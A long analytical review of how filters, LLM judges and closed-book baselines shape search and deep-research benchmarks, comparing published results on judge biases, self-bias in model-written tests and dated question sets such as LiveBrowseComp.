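A forced-choice validator and AFLite work in nearly the same way, by comparing a model's answer with a stored label. Builders who are validating labels take a mismatch as a sign that the item is faulty and delete it, which raises scores. Those who want a hard benchmark instead delete items the model answers correctly, because they take a match as a sign that the item is easy, and this lowers scores.

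When a model's answer doesn't match the label, the label is often wrong, and when it does match, the item is often trivial. But validation that removes mismatches also loses sound items that expose a weakness of models, and an attempt-based filter that removes matches keeps faulty items because no model can match a wrong answer.

Search benchmarks use both kinds of rule. Discarding questions that a model answers from memory removes successes. *EvoBrowseComp* and *KARL* also have rules that remove failures, because the failed questions may be broken.

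Filtering can bias a safety benchmark in the same way. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese, keeps a harmful question only if at least two of five model families refuse to answer it. Refusal is the right response, so this rule deletes questions that at least four of the five families fail. The paper reports that the filtering families score higher on average than other models, and attributes this to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. This comparison can detect whether the filter favours some models over others, but detecting whether it raises all models' scores would require scores on the deleted questions.

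*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of filter in one pipeline and published scores after each step. The benchmark consists of programming problems written by a DeepSeek model, with tests that decide whether a solution is correct. The team first discarded every problem that a fairly weak model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved in all ten of its attempts. DeepSeek-R1 then acted as a judge and looked for tests that did not match their problems, such as tests that checked something the problem never asked for. The table shows the average share of problems solved at each stage, for a sample that began with 3,600 problems in six programming languages.

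| Model | All problems | After removing easy problems | After the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

The difficulty filter lowered every score by 18 to 23 points, and the judge then raised every score by 5 to 7.5. Only DeepSeek-V3 and o3 changed places. DeepSeek-R1, the judge, gained the most points, although Qwen gained more in proportion to its earlier score.

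Part of the second change is surely an improvement. Every model fails a problem whose test is broken, so deleting such problems raises scores for a good reason. For Qwen's score to rise from 17.1% to 22.0%, the judge must have removed at least about 22% of the remaining problems, and the models must have failed more of those than of the problems it kept. But models also fail problems that are merely hard, and the grammar study shows that a judge can mistake hard items for faulty ones. Six annotators found 87.6% of the finished benchmark valid in these languages, but Chou and colleagues report no human check of the problems the judge deleted, so we don't know how much of the rise is justified.

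The team used DeepSeek models at several stages, hoping that favourable and unfavourable biases would balance. Even if they do, the remaining tasks may not be representative. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 sound tasks. A judge wrongly deletes 20 tasks that the system fails, and a difficulty filter deletes 30 that it solves. The system still scores 60%, solving 30 of the remaining 50, but half of the tasks are gone, including many of the easiest and some of the most revealing.

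### How far the results carry to deep research

No published study seems to have removed the search-necessity filter from a deep-research pipeline and measured the difference. Wang and colleagues and *MiroEval* report scores for the tasks that passed their filters, but neither seems to report any for the rejected tasks. Arya ran all of RECON's evaluations on the 1,414 questions that passed the closed-book vote. *OfficeQA Pro* allows a partial comparison, because the 113 questions that its difficulty filter removed are still in the larger OfficeQA Full set. The two agents used for filtering solved all 113, which skews the comparison for them. If one of them solved half of the 133 harder questions that the filter kept, it would score 73% on the full set.

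The closest ablations (experiments that remove one component to measure its effect) are on training data. *SearchEyes* (2026) trains an agent to search with text and images. Without the filter that removes training questions with shortcuts, the agent's average score on four benchmarks dropped by 7.7 points. The filter mainly removed questions that a single search could answer, so the result is little evidence about questions a model can answer from memory.

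Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the use of memory in *FORT-Searcher*. They ran a search agent on several public sets of training questions and recorded whether it named the correct answer before any retrieved page contained it. This happened in 20% of the successful runs on one set, OpenSeeker, where the agent made about 50 retrieval calls per success. An agent can therefore search at length for an answer it already had. A search-necessity filter should remove such tasks, but the experiment did not test whether a filter finds them.

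Some effects of attempt-based filters should carry over because they follow from the selection. Scores will fall when a filter removes tasks that systems can do, and systems that resemble the filter model will usually lose more. But scores are unlikely to drop almost to chance again, as they did on MNLI. AFLite trained dozens of classifiers on thousands of labeled examples and often deleted most of the test set, while RECON's closed-book vote removed 12%. A system that answered 60% of the questions correctly before a 12% cut would still score about 55% afterwards, even if it had answered every deleted question correctly.

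Even the direction of a qualification filter's effect on scores is uncertain. The judge in DeepResearchEval reads a task but never tries to answer it, so it has less opportunity than a forced-choice validator to treat its own failure as a fault in the task. Its requirements for recent information and several sources should mostly remove simple tasks and so lower scores, but its requirement that a task suit the fictional user could remove demanding tasks and raise scores. The grammar study is more relevant to filters that delete tasks when a model's answer doesn't match the reference.

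The grammar study also had an unusually good standard, the majority judgment of 12 or 20 native speakers, because whether a sentence is acceptable depends on native speakers. The experts who reviewed DeepResearchEval's tasks agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so a similar study of research tasks would first need clearer criteria or more reviewers. The grammar study tested only small models, while research systems often run on the filter model itself or on models just as strong, so the stable ranking it found may not hold for them.

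The missing experiment would not be very expensive. For DeepResearchEval, the nine systems would have to write 405 reports on the 45 discarded tasks, fewer than half of the 900 they wrote for the benchmark. The systems' underlying models should also answer both groups of tasks without search, because the discarded tasks may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memory. If the search-necessity filter works, search should improve answers more on the kept tasks than on the discarded ones.

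## Experiments on judges and on models that write their own tests

Until someone runs that comparison, most of the evidence about such filters comes from experiments on their individual steps. In a pipeline like DeepResearchEval's, one model writes the tasks, answers them from memory and grades the answers. Researchers have measured how well models do on tests they wrote themselves, and how fairly they grade their own answers and those of others. Most of these studies rank models or compare pairs of answers, and none screens tasks for whether they need search, so applying their results to a search-necessity filter requires inference.

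### Models that take their own tests

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, define self-bias as the amount by which a model's own test overstates its ability. Raw scores can't show this, because one test may simply be easier than another. The team therefore compares each model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

relative performance = model's score / average score of the reference models

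self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

If a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative performance is 1.10. If it matches their average on a human-written test, its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding and took one another's tests. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or about 6 and 3.5 percentage points where the reference models average 60%.

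The human-written tests are public, and some of the models had probably trained on them. This inflates those models' scores on these tests, so their self-bias looks too small and the other models' self-bias looks too large. Yuan and colleagues found that this explained why a few models seemed to do badly on every generated test.

The team also measured three possible causes separately.

| Cause | What the model under test contributes | Mathematics | Language understanding |
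|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | it rephrases human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | it writes the questions; another model, o3-mini, rephrases and answers them | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong reference answers | it supplies the reference answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but wrong reference answers clearly matter most. A model that makes a mistake when it writes the answer key tends to repeat the mistake when it takes the test, and the mistake then matches the key and counts as correct.

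The earlier calculation of how label errors accumulate assumed that no attempt matches a wrong reference answer. That assumption fails if one model writes the reference answer from memory and then attempts the question from memory, because it can repeat its own error. A search-necessity filter would then discard the faulty question because the model seemed to answer it without searching, rather than because the reference answer was wrong. This should happen less often when the reference answers come from web pages, since the model would need to have learned the same error.

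The effect of question choice is small, but it is a reason to include the model that writes the tasks among the filter models. If a model tends to write about things it knows, it should be good at catching those of its own questions that can be answered without search.

### When the test writer also judges

Some tasks have no answer key, so a model that writes the test may also have to score the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied these two roles separately in translation tasks. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, mainly on translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. They avoided major languages because all three models translate them almost perfectly, which leaves too little difference between the models to rank them well.

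In the first condition, a model wrote 200 texts in each language, all three models translated them, and an independent metric scored the translations. In the second, a model scored translations of texts that people had written. In the third, a model both wrote the texts and scored the translations. The team then took each model's average rank on the test it controlled and subtracted its average rank on the tests the other two controlled. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means that a model ranked better on its own test.

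| Role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges the answers | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models favoured themselves significantly more when they both wrote and judged the test than when they only wrote it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the combined bias is not the sum of the two. GPT favoured itself more as a judge alone than in both roles, and only Claude's combined figure is clearly larger than each of its separate ones. Every model ranked itself first when it held both roles, but at most one of them can be the best translator, so at least two of the three tests ranked the wrong model first.

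The other two models' rankings are an imperfect standard because those models have their own biases. The result for test writing is more reliable because the metric that scored the translations is unrelated to any of the three models.

Much of the test writers' advantage seems to come from repetitive texts. The models were instructed to vary topic, length and style, yet 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara were full of repeated phrases, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than their competitors did. Using the 50 most varied of the 200 texts instead of the 50 least varied reduced the test-writing bias from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT, and removed it for Claude. When the models also judged the translations, the reduction for GPT was no longer significant.

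Asking the models for a reference translation along with each text also led them to choose texts that were easier for them to translate. On Bemba, Gemini's error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A model that must supply an answer with every question might likewise avoid questions it can't answer, and so write more questions that need no search.

These biases are much weaker in English, the language of most deep-research tasks. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no self-bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. On open-ended chat prompts in English, Gemini and Claude showed almost none (−0.02 and 0.01). GPT's self-bias was −0.21, but GPT also ranked the other two models about 0.1 better than their other rankings, so perhaps half of that bias was general leniency.

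### What judges overrate

When a judge overrates a no-search baseline, the benchmark can lose a good task, so it matters which answers judges overrate. Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answer may be better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's verdicts with those of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It finds that self-preference depends partly on the style of the answers and on the data used in the later stages of the judge's training. A judge from another company may therefore share some of the preference if it was trained on similar data.

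Layout affects judges' verdicts more than most builders probably expect. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time.

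The judges differed in whether they favored longer answers. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred the padded version (scores of 0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). When the longer answer was actually more complete, all five judges chose it over a truncated copy at least 88% of the time.

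A no-search report tends to be long and well formatted even when the model has invented its figures, so a judge's preferences for length and formatting would probably lead a filter to discard good tasks. The size of the effect is hard to predict. A judge that nearly always picks the formatted answer over a plain one with equal content may score it only slightly higher when grading it alone, and a slightly higher score changes the filter's decision only for baselines near the cut-off.

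The most detailed figures on confident tone and cited authority come from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They started with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. A model then rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained a superficially appealing feature, such as an assured tone or an appeal to an authority, and the better answer lost it. To test the effect of order, they put the worse answer first. The table shows how often a judge that had chosen correctly before the change chose wrongly after it.

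| Judge | Greater length | Attractive formatting | Confident tone | Cited authority | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 6% | 3% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 14% | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 22% | 18% | 13% | 46% |
| Prometheus-7B, trained to judge | 51% | 53% | 68% | 63% | 31% |

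These rates overstate the harm in one respect, because some verdicts would have changed anyway. Across all 12 biases in the study, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong but 291 wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, while Prometheus's fell by 20.

The rates for length, formatting, tone and authority are probably also too low because of how the team filtered the pairs. To make sure that the rewriting had not changed which answer was better, the team kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the original winner. This removed 149 of the 500 pairs for confident tone and 120 of the 500 for authority. Some of those rewrites must have changed which answer was better, but in other cases Gemini may have shown the bias being measured, and those pairs would have been the most revealing.

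Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a judge keeps a verdict it should change. They made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Human annotators had confirmed which edits should change the verdict. When the judges' cut-offs were set so that about 95% of verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, only 32% changed after edits that should have changed them. The judges were better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it had lost a "may" or a stated condition. The difference was 12 percentage points, and its direction was the same for all seven judges.

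In a search-necessity filter, a judge with this weakness would give similar marks to "ridership may have risen" and "ridership rose substantially", although only the first is an honest answer from memory. Cited authority should influence a strong judge less, given Zhou and colleagues' figures of 3% to 11% for the four larger models. But a judge without search can't check whether a cited report exists, and a no-search baseline may well cite reports that don't exist.

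The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. On pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is better and the other is superficially attractive, Soumik found that requiring step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. A five-part scoring rubric left Claude's accuracy unchanged and lowered Llama's from 67% to 59%. Rewording a filter's prompt will therefore probably change which tasks pass, but whether the selection gets better or worse will depend on the judge.

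### Answers the judge cannot check

Judging answers is unusually hard in a search-necessity filter. The filter should keep tasks that models can't answer from memory, and those are the tasks on which a judge without search is least able to detect wrong answers. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Krumdick and others, which found that judges are unreliable on problems beyond their own ability.

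*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. On the general-knowledge questions, the models picked the wrong answer 40% to 49% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After another model rewrote the wrong answers to exploit biases the team had discovered, the error rate across all subjects rose by an average of 6.9 points. The team counted only biases that raised errors on this same set, so the average increase would probably be smaller on new questions. Frontier models know far more than these seven, but they also lack the relevant knowledge when a task concerns events after their training ended.

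Seeing a reference answer helps a judge a great deal, but doesn't make it fully reliable. In *DKL*, a paper on adding knowledge to language models, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B reference answers and had it mark answers to questions about two technical manuals. It agreed with the human majority on 34 of 35 answers written with retrieved passages (97%), but on only 64 of 76 written from memory (84%). The human markers also agreed less with one another about the answers from memory, which were longer and often contained invented or irrelevant details.

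In the 12 disagreements on answers from memory, the judge rejected eight of the 33 answers that people considered correct and accepted four of the 43 that they considered wrong. If a search-necessity filter had these error rates, and models could answer 60 of its 200 candidates from memory, it would discard about 45 of those 60 and 13 of the 140 that need search. The share of tasks answerable from memory would fall from 30% to 10%, but about one in five discarded tasks would need search. A judge of research reports has no reference answer, so its error rates are probably higher.

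The evidence on whether judges are reluctant to reject is mixed. The three models in the grammar study flagged very few of the labels that people rejected, and Chen and colleagues' judges missed most of the edits that mattered. But Llama rejected correct answers from memory more often than it accepted wrong ones. Judges may reject more when they have a strict reference answer and approve more when they read a fluent report with nothing to compare it with.

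### Two favourable results

Bhushan and colleagues also used a judge to filter their questions. Llama 3.1 70B rated each question and its reference answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the team kept only those with a 10. This cut one set from 425 questions to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. People had examined 50 questions from each set and found 24 of the 100 ill-formed: vague, incomplete or impossible to understand out of context. The filter removed 17 of these 24 (about 71%).

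The paper doesn't report how many good questions the filter removed, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. People judged 18% of the first sample and 30% of the second to be ill-formed. The estimates of discarded questions below assume that these shares hold for the full sets and that the filter caught 71% of the ill-formed questions in both.

| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
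| Questions discarded | 112 | 715 |
| Ill-formed questions among them | about 54 | about 480 |
| Good questions among them | about 58 | about 230 |
| Ill-formed share before and after | 18% → 7% | 30% → 13% |

On this estimate, the filter more than halved the share of ill-formed questions, but it also removed about one good question in six or seven. The sample had only 24 ill-formed questions, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. Filtering out ill-formed questions is also easier than checking whether research tasks qualify, because a reader can often tell from the text alone that a question is vague, but not whether a task needs search.

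The second favourable result concerns family bias. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on computer security threats, used GPT-4 to score answers that combined several reports. It tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. On a sample covering a fifth of the material, GPT-4's agreement with three experts was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.93 among the experts. Stylistic bias differed by only 0.013 between answers from GPT models and other answers, whereas the best and worst systems differed by at least 0.16 on each task that GPT-4 scored.

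This suggests that a judge with a detailed rubric can score models from its own family with little bias. However, GPT-4 was scoring later models from the same company, not its own answers, and a measure of stylistic bias would not reveal factual mistakes that the whole family shares.

### Testing the usual remedies

The most common advice is to use a judge from another model family. This should reduce self-preference, but Soumik's results suggest that it would do little to reduce the preference for formatted text, which judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all showed. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies also share mistakes, and using a judge from another family would not remove these.

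Mixing model families works better for writing tests than for judging them. In Yuan and colleagues' main mathematics experiment, self-bias averaged 0.121. It fell only to 0.100 when the models pooled their lists of topics, rephrased one another's questions and checked one another's reference answers. Combining questions from several writers then cut it to 0.022, and giving more weight to writers whose tests agreed with the combined ranking cut it to 0.014. Across all tasks and methods, the full procedure raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.66 to 0.83 and used about 30% more tokens.

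Most of that gain probably comes from dilution. When three models each wrote a third of the questions, self-bias was 0.031, about what one would expect if each model kept its advantage on its own third. Mixing writers makes a benchmark fairer to the models that wrote it, but it doesn't make the questions more likely to need search.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently judges compared six answers to each of 650 questions. Panels of judges helped moderately, improving performance by up to 15%. Asking a judge to write its own rubric first reduced contradictory verdicts on the same pair by 16%. But the study measured consistency without human labels, and judges that share a mistake can still be consistent.

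Order swaps, which show a judge the same pair of answers in both orders, have produced conflicting results. Feng and colleagues found that even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in their preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, while Soumik found almost no order bias. The results probably differ because Soumik used identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, whereas Feng and colleagues used different answers of similar quality.

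Soumik also tested the remedy, recording a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders disagreed. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, it lowered the accuracy of all five judges because many correct verdicts became ties. GPT-4o's accuracy fell the most, by 11 points. The remedy does not apply to a filter that grades one baseline at a time, because there is no order to swap.

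Combining an order swap with a rubric and step-by-step analysis gave the highest agreement with MT-Bench's human votes, 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.5% for Claude, up from 58.0%. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean less bias, because Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of those votes from surface features alone. Step-by-step analysis by itself reduced the preference for formatting from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude, but a strong preference remained in both. For a filter, stripping the formatting from every baseline before grading would be simpler.

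Giving the judge evidence is the most direct way to address unchecked facts, but it doesn't remove every error. Bhushan and colleagues' results show this for reference answers, and the results of DeepResearchEval's fact-checking agent show it for search. A judge with search should catch more invented figures and so discard fewer good tasks. It might also become too strict and mark down a sufficient answer because the web has more detail, in which case the filter would keep tasks that don't need search. A builder could measure both effects by grading the same baseline answers with and without search results and having people read the answers whose verdicts differ.

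## What happens when tools are removed from published search benchmarks

A no-search baseline can also test a benchmark after publication, because anyone who has the questions can run a model on them without tools and count its correct answers. *LiveBrowseComp* reports such a test for four benchmarks that developers use to compare search agents. It also reports two experiments on how agents behave with search on, and presents a new set of questions about facts too recent and obscure for most models to know.

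### Four attempts without tools

Six models tried each question in four benchmarks four times without tools. The benchmarks were BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, which contain questions about facts that are hard to find; GAIA, which tests general assistants that use tools; and Humanity's Last Exam. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, pass@4 (the share of questions answered correctly in at least one attempt) averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%, with the highest score from Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp.

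The average includes Humanity's Last Exam, where success without search is unsurprising. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) describes that exam as mainly a test of domain knowledge and problem solving, and notes that search raised GPT-5's score only from 24.8% to 30.7%. The BrowseComp figures are better evidence of a problem, because BrowseComp is supposed to test browsing.

Allowing four attempts makes these scores higher than a user would see from single answers. MiniMax's closed-book score of 44.5% is consistent with an average accuracy per attempt anywhere from 11%, if it got each of those questions right only once, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time. Four attempts also raise scores with search: MiniMax's pass@4 with tools was 73.0%, but its average over four attempts was 60.4%. Dividing the closed-book 44.5% by 60.4% would suggest that memory could account for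 up to 74% of its score with tools. Dividing by 73.0%, which is also a pass@4 score, lowers that limit to 61%.

The number of attempts also explains part of the contrast with *BrowseComp-V³*, where the best model got only 12% right without tools, with one attempt per question.

A correct closed-book answer doesn't show how the model got it. The model may have seen the question and its answer in training. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang et al.) cites an Anthropic report that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. The model may instead know the facts behind the clues and work out the answer without a leak, which checks for copied text would not detect. Or it may make a "best educated guess", as the closed-book prompt told models to do when uncertain. Publishing how often a model answered each question correctly would help separate these cases, since a model usually repeats an answer it knows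 well but seldom repeats a lucky guess.

### Searching with the supporting pages removed

The second test checked whether models also rely on memory when they can search. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents in place of the live web. BrowseComp-Plus labels which documents support each answer, which are irrelevant, and which look relevant but don't help. *LiveBrowseComp* removed the supporting documents from the search index and let the agents search the rest.

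Average pass@4 was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without any tools. No model reached 10%. MiniMax dropped the most, to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 dropped from 25.5% to 2.3%.

The team calls this pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. In its view, agents form a hypothesis from memory and use search mainly to confirm it, so they fail when nothing confirms it. But if the agents had relied on memory alone, their scores should have stayed near 26%. The fall shows that what they retrieve strongly affects their final answers. A less worrying explanation is that an agent may drop an answer it can't support, as many users would want.

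The instructions may also have contributed. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a guess, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid "unsupported speculation". The misleading documents, which stayed in the index, may have had an effect too. Repeating the test with the instruction to guess, and then with only irrelevant documents in the index, would show how much each matters.

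### Where the queries come from

For the third test, the team traced the key information in each search query to where it first appeared, either in the model's own reasoning or in a retrieved document. For every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

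The origin of the queries is weak evidence of recall. A person looking for an obscure film would also think of candidates and check them, most of them wrong. The test counts a query about a wrong candidate the same as a query about a remembered answer. Deng and colleagues' measure, whether an agent names the correct answer before any retrieved page contains it, comes closer to detecting memory. The low use of evidence is more troubling, because it is a weakness in searching regardless of what the agent already knew.

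### Questions about the last 90 days

To measure search without help from memory, *LiveBrowseComp* selects questions by date instead of by testing whether a model can answer them without searching. Each of its 335 human-written questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. These facts come from six continuously updated databases covering news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes.

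Filters for each database then remove well-known events. For example, a film counts as more obscure if it has few votes and no box-office revenue. Models still have a small role. One rates news articles for audience, fame and social impact, which helped cut 459,000 articles to about 1,000. Four others produce candidate answers, which human verifiers use to check whether a question has a second valid answer.

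The verifiers also look for older pages, and reject the question if these can replace all the recent ones. Three more people try to solve each question, and the team removes it if any of them succeeds within 30 minutes.

One question asks for the title of an eight-minute documentary about diaspora, released in March 2026, with clues that include a production company named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. In another, only a clue is recent. The question leads from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 to an older one in an email marketing tool, and asks for the older one's year. The answer is 2020, which a model could guess without following the clues.

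Such guesses must have been rare, because without tools every model scored below 2%, answering at most six questions correctly. With search, the average accuracy of 11 models ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its main table give drops of 14 to 36 points, with an average of 29.

People found BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp about equally hard, with annotators who had not written any of the questions solving 30% and 31% of them, respectively. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that models do worse on the new questions because memory no longer helps them. But the two sets may still differ in difficulty for models. All the models used one search service, which may cover obscure new pages poorly, and an agent might also find leaked BrowseComp answers online.

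Models with higher closed-book scores showed only a weak tendency to lose more points, which suggests that memory was not the main cause. MiniMax scored 44.5% closed-book and lost 32 points, while GLM 5.1 scored 23.3% and lost 34. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest closed-book score in the blocked-search comparison, 19.7%, and still lost 30 points.

The rankings also changed less than the paper suggests. The rank correlation between BrowseComp and the new benchmark is 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the top three models on both BrowseComp and the new benchmark. Much of the change comes from DeepSeek V3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.92.

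### How long a dated question stays fresh

Screening by date requires no filter model, so it doesn't put any particular model at a disadvantage. But like the memory screen in OfficeQA Pro, it becomes less effective as new models learn more. The recent facts in *LiveBrowseComp* date from about early 2026. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists developers' published knowledge cutoffs: March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the end of April for GPT-6 Astra and June for Claude Opus 5.5. No published results seem to show how these models do on *LiveBrowseComp* without tools.

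*LIVENEWSBENCH* shows how quickly the questions in a dated set can become answerable without search. A model writes the questions from recent news articles, and Zhang and colleagues plan to replace them every quarter. In their first test, on events from November and December 2025, models without internet access scored between 3.5% and 21.5%. The models inferred some of the correct answers. For example, when asked which US agency had attacked a dock in Venezuela, several reasoned that it was probably the CIA. Scores were still far lower than on FreshQA and SealQA-Hard, two older sets that keep their questions and update the answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on FreshQA and 46.5% on SealQA-Hard offline.

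Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), a vendor's test of a commercial search product, includes runs without search on 1,329 *LIVENEWSBENCH* questions about events that were then 8 to 16 months old. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 50.7% of them correctly, and GLM-5.2 only 2.8%. GPT's accuracy was 64% on events from May 2025 and 34% on events from December. For November and December together it was about 42%, roughly twice the best score in the original test, although the two question sets were not identical. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 12% on the December events. One model can therefore know the answers to questions that another would need to search for, although a low score may also reflect a model's tendency not to guess.

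The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* may take longer to become answerable without search, because far fewer pages discuss an eight-minute documentary than an attack on a dock. But the questions are public, so later models may train on them.

Benchmark builders can check whether their questions postdate each new model's knowledge. *FinCutBench* (2026) does this for financial knowledge, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each month. A model answers each question three times without evidence, and its accuracy by month shows roughly where its knowledge ends. *BioStudyBench* cites evidence that models keep using later knowledge even when told to ignore what they learned after a given date, so it takes its tasks only from papers that appeared after the latest cutoff among the models it tests.

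The need to replace questions regularly favours automation. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that its human checks make it expensive to extend, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that their first release cost only $700 because models do most of the work. Builders who use dates to avoid a model-based screen may therefore still rely on models to write and check the questions.

### Whether to discard answerable tasks

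The case for discarding starts from the argument in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that a score supports a claim about an ability only if success requires that ability. The paper measures the inflation from a shortcut as the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. If a benchmark is meant to measure how well a system finds information, recalling the answer is a shortcut. A developer could raise a BrowseComp score by training the model on more text, without changing its search methods.

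But users also ask about things that models already know. Many requests resemble the transport comparison, where a model may know Tallinn's early results but not last year's. *BrowseComp-V³* provides some evidence about such partial knowledge, because its annotators divided each question into sub-goals. Without tools, Gemini 3 Flash completed 41% of the sub-goals on average but answered only 12% of the questions correctly. With tools, it completed 47% and answered 24% correctly. A filter that removed every task a model can partly answer would remove many realistic ones.

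Prior knowledge is also part of doing research well. A specialist knows which names to search for, notices when a source is probably wrong, and can tell when a search is unnecessary. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) studied the decision to search, mainly with questions based on Wikipedia. On 400 questions, allowing search raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% but increased the average number of tokens from 1,069 to 6,829. In a larger set, the average gain was about 6 points, with a standard deviation of 21 points between questions. The methods tested for predicting which questions would benefit explained less than 2% of this variation. A benchmark that keeps only questions that require search can't test this decision, because searching is always the right choice.

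Selecting for recency and obscurity also changes the subject matter. *LiveBrowseComp* favours little-known films, minor games and software flaws, and includes history, law or established science only when a question also involves a recent fact. Recent facts can also be unsettled. In Braintrust's test, models with search answered 88% of questions about sports but only 75% of those about disasters, where casualty figures change and sources disagree. Handling such facts is a useful ability, but it differs from finding an old document in an archive.

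These objections are stronger against discarding tasks from a benchmark meant to represent what users ask than from one meant only to measure how well a system finds information it lacks.

### Reporting scores with and without search

Builders can also keep every task and run each system twice, once with search and once without. *REDSearcher* (2026), which describes a search agent, argues that the gain from tools is a better measure of search ability than the final score. The run without search adds little compute. In the 400-question test by Ning and colleagues, it used about a sixth as many tokens as the run with search.

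However, the gain favours models that answer fewer questions correctly without search. Suppose model A answers 40 of 100 questions without search, model B answers 10, and each uses search to answer half of the questions it missed. A improves from 40% to 70% and B from 10% to 55%, so B gains 45 points and A only 30, although they search equally well. Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain corrects for this and gives 50% for both. The table applies the same correction to Braintrust's results.

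| Model | Without search | With You.com search | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | 76.4 | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | 72.6 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 54.5 | 72% |
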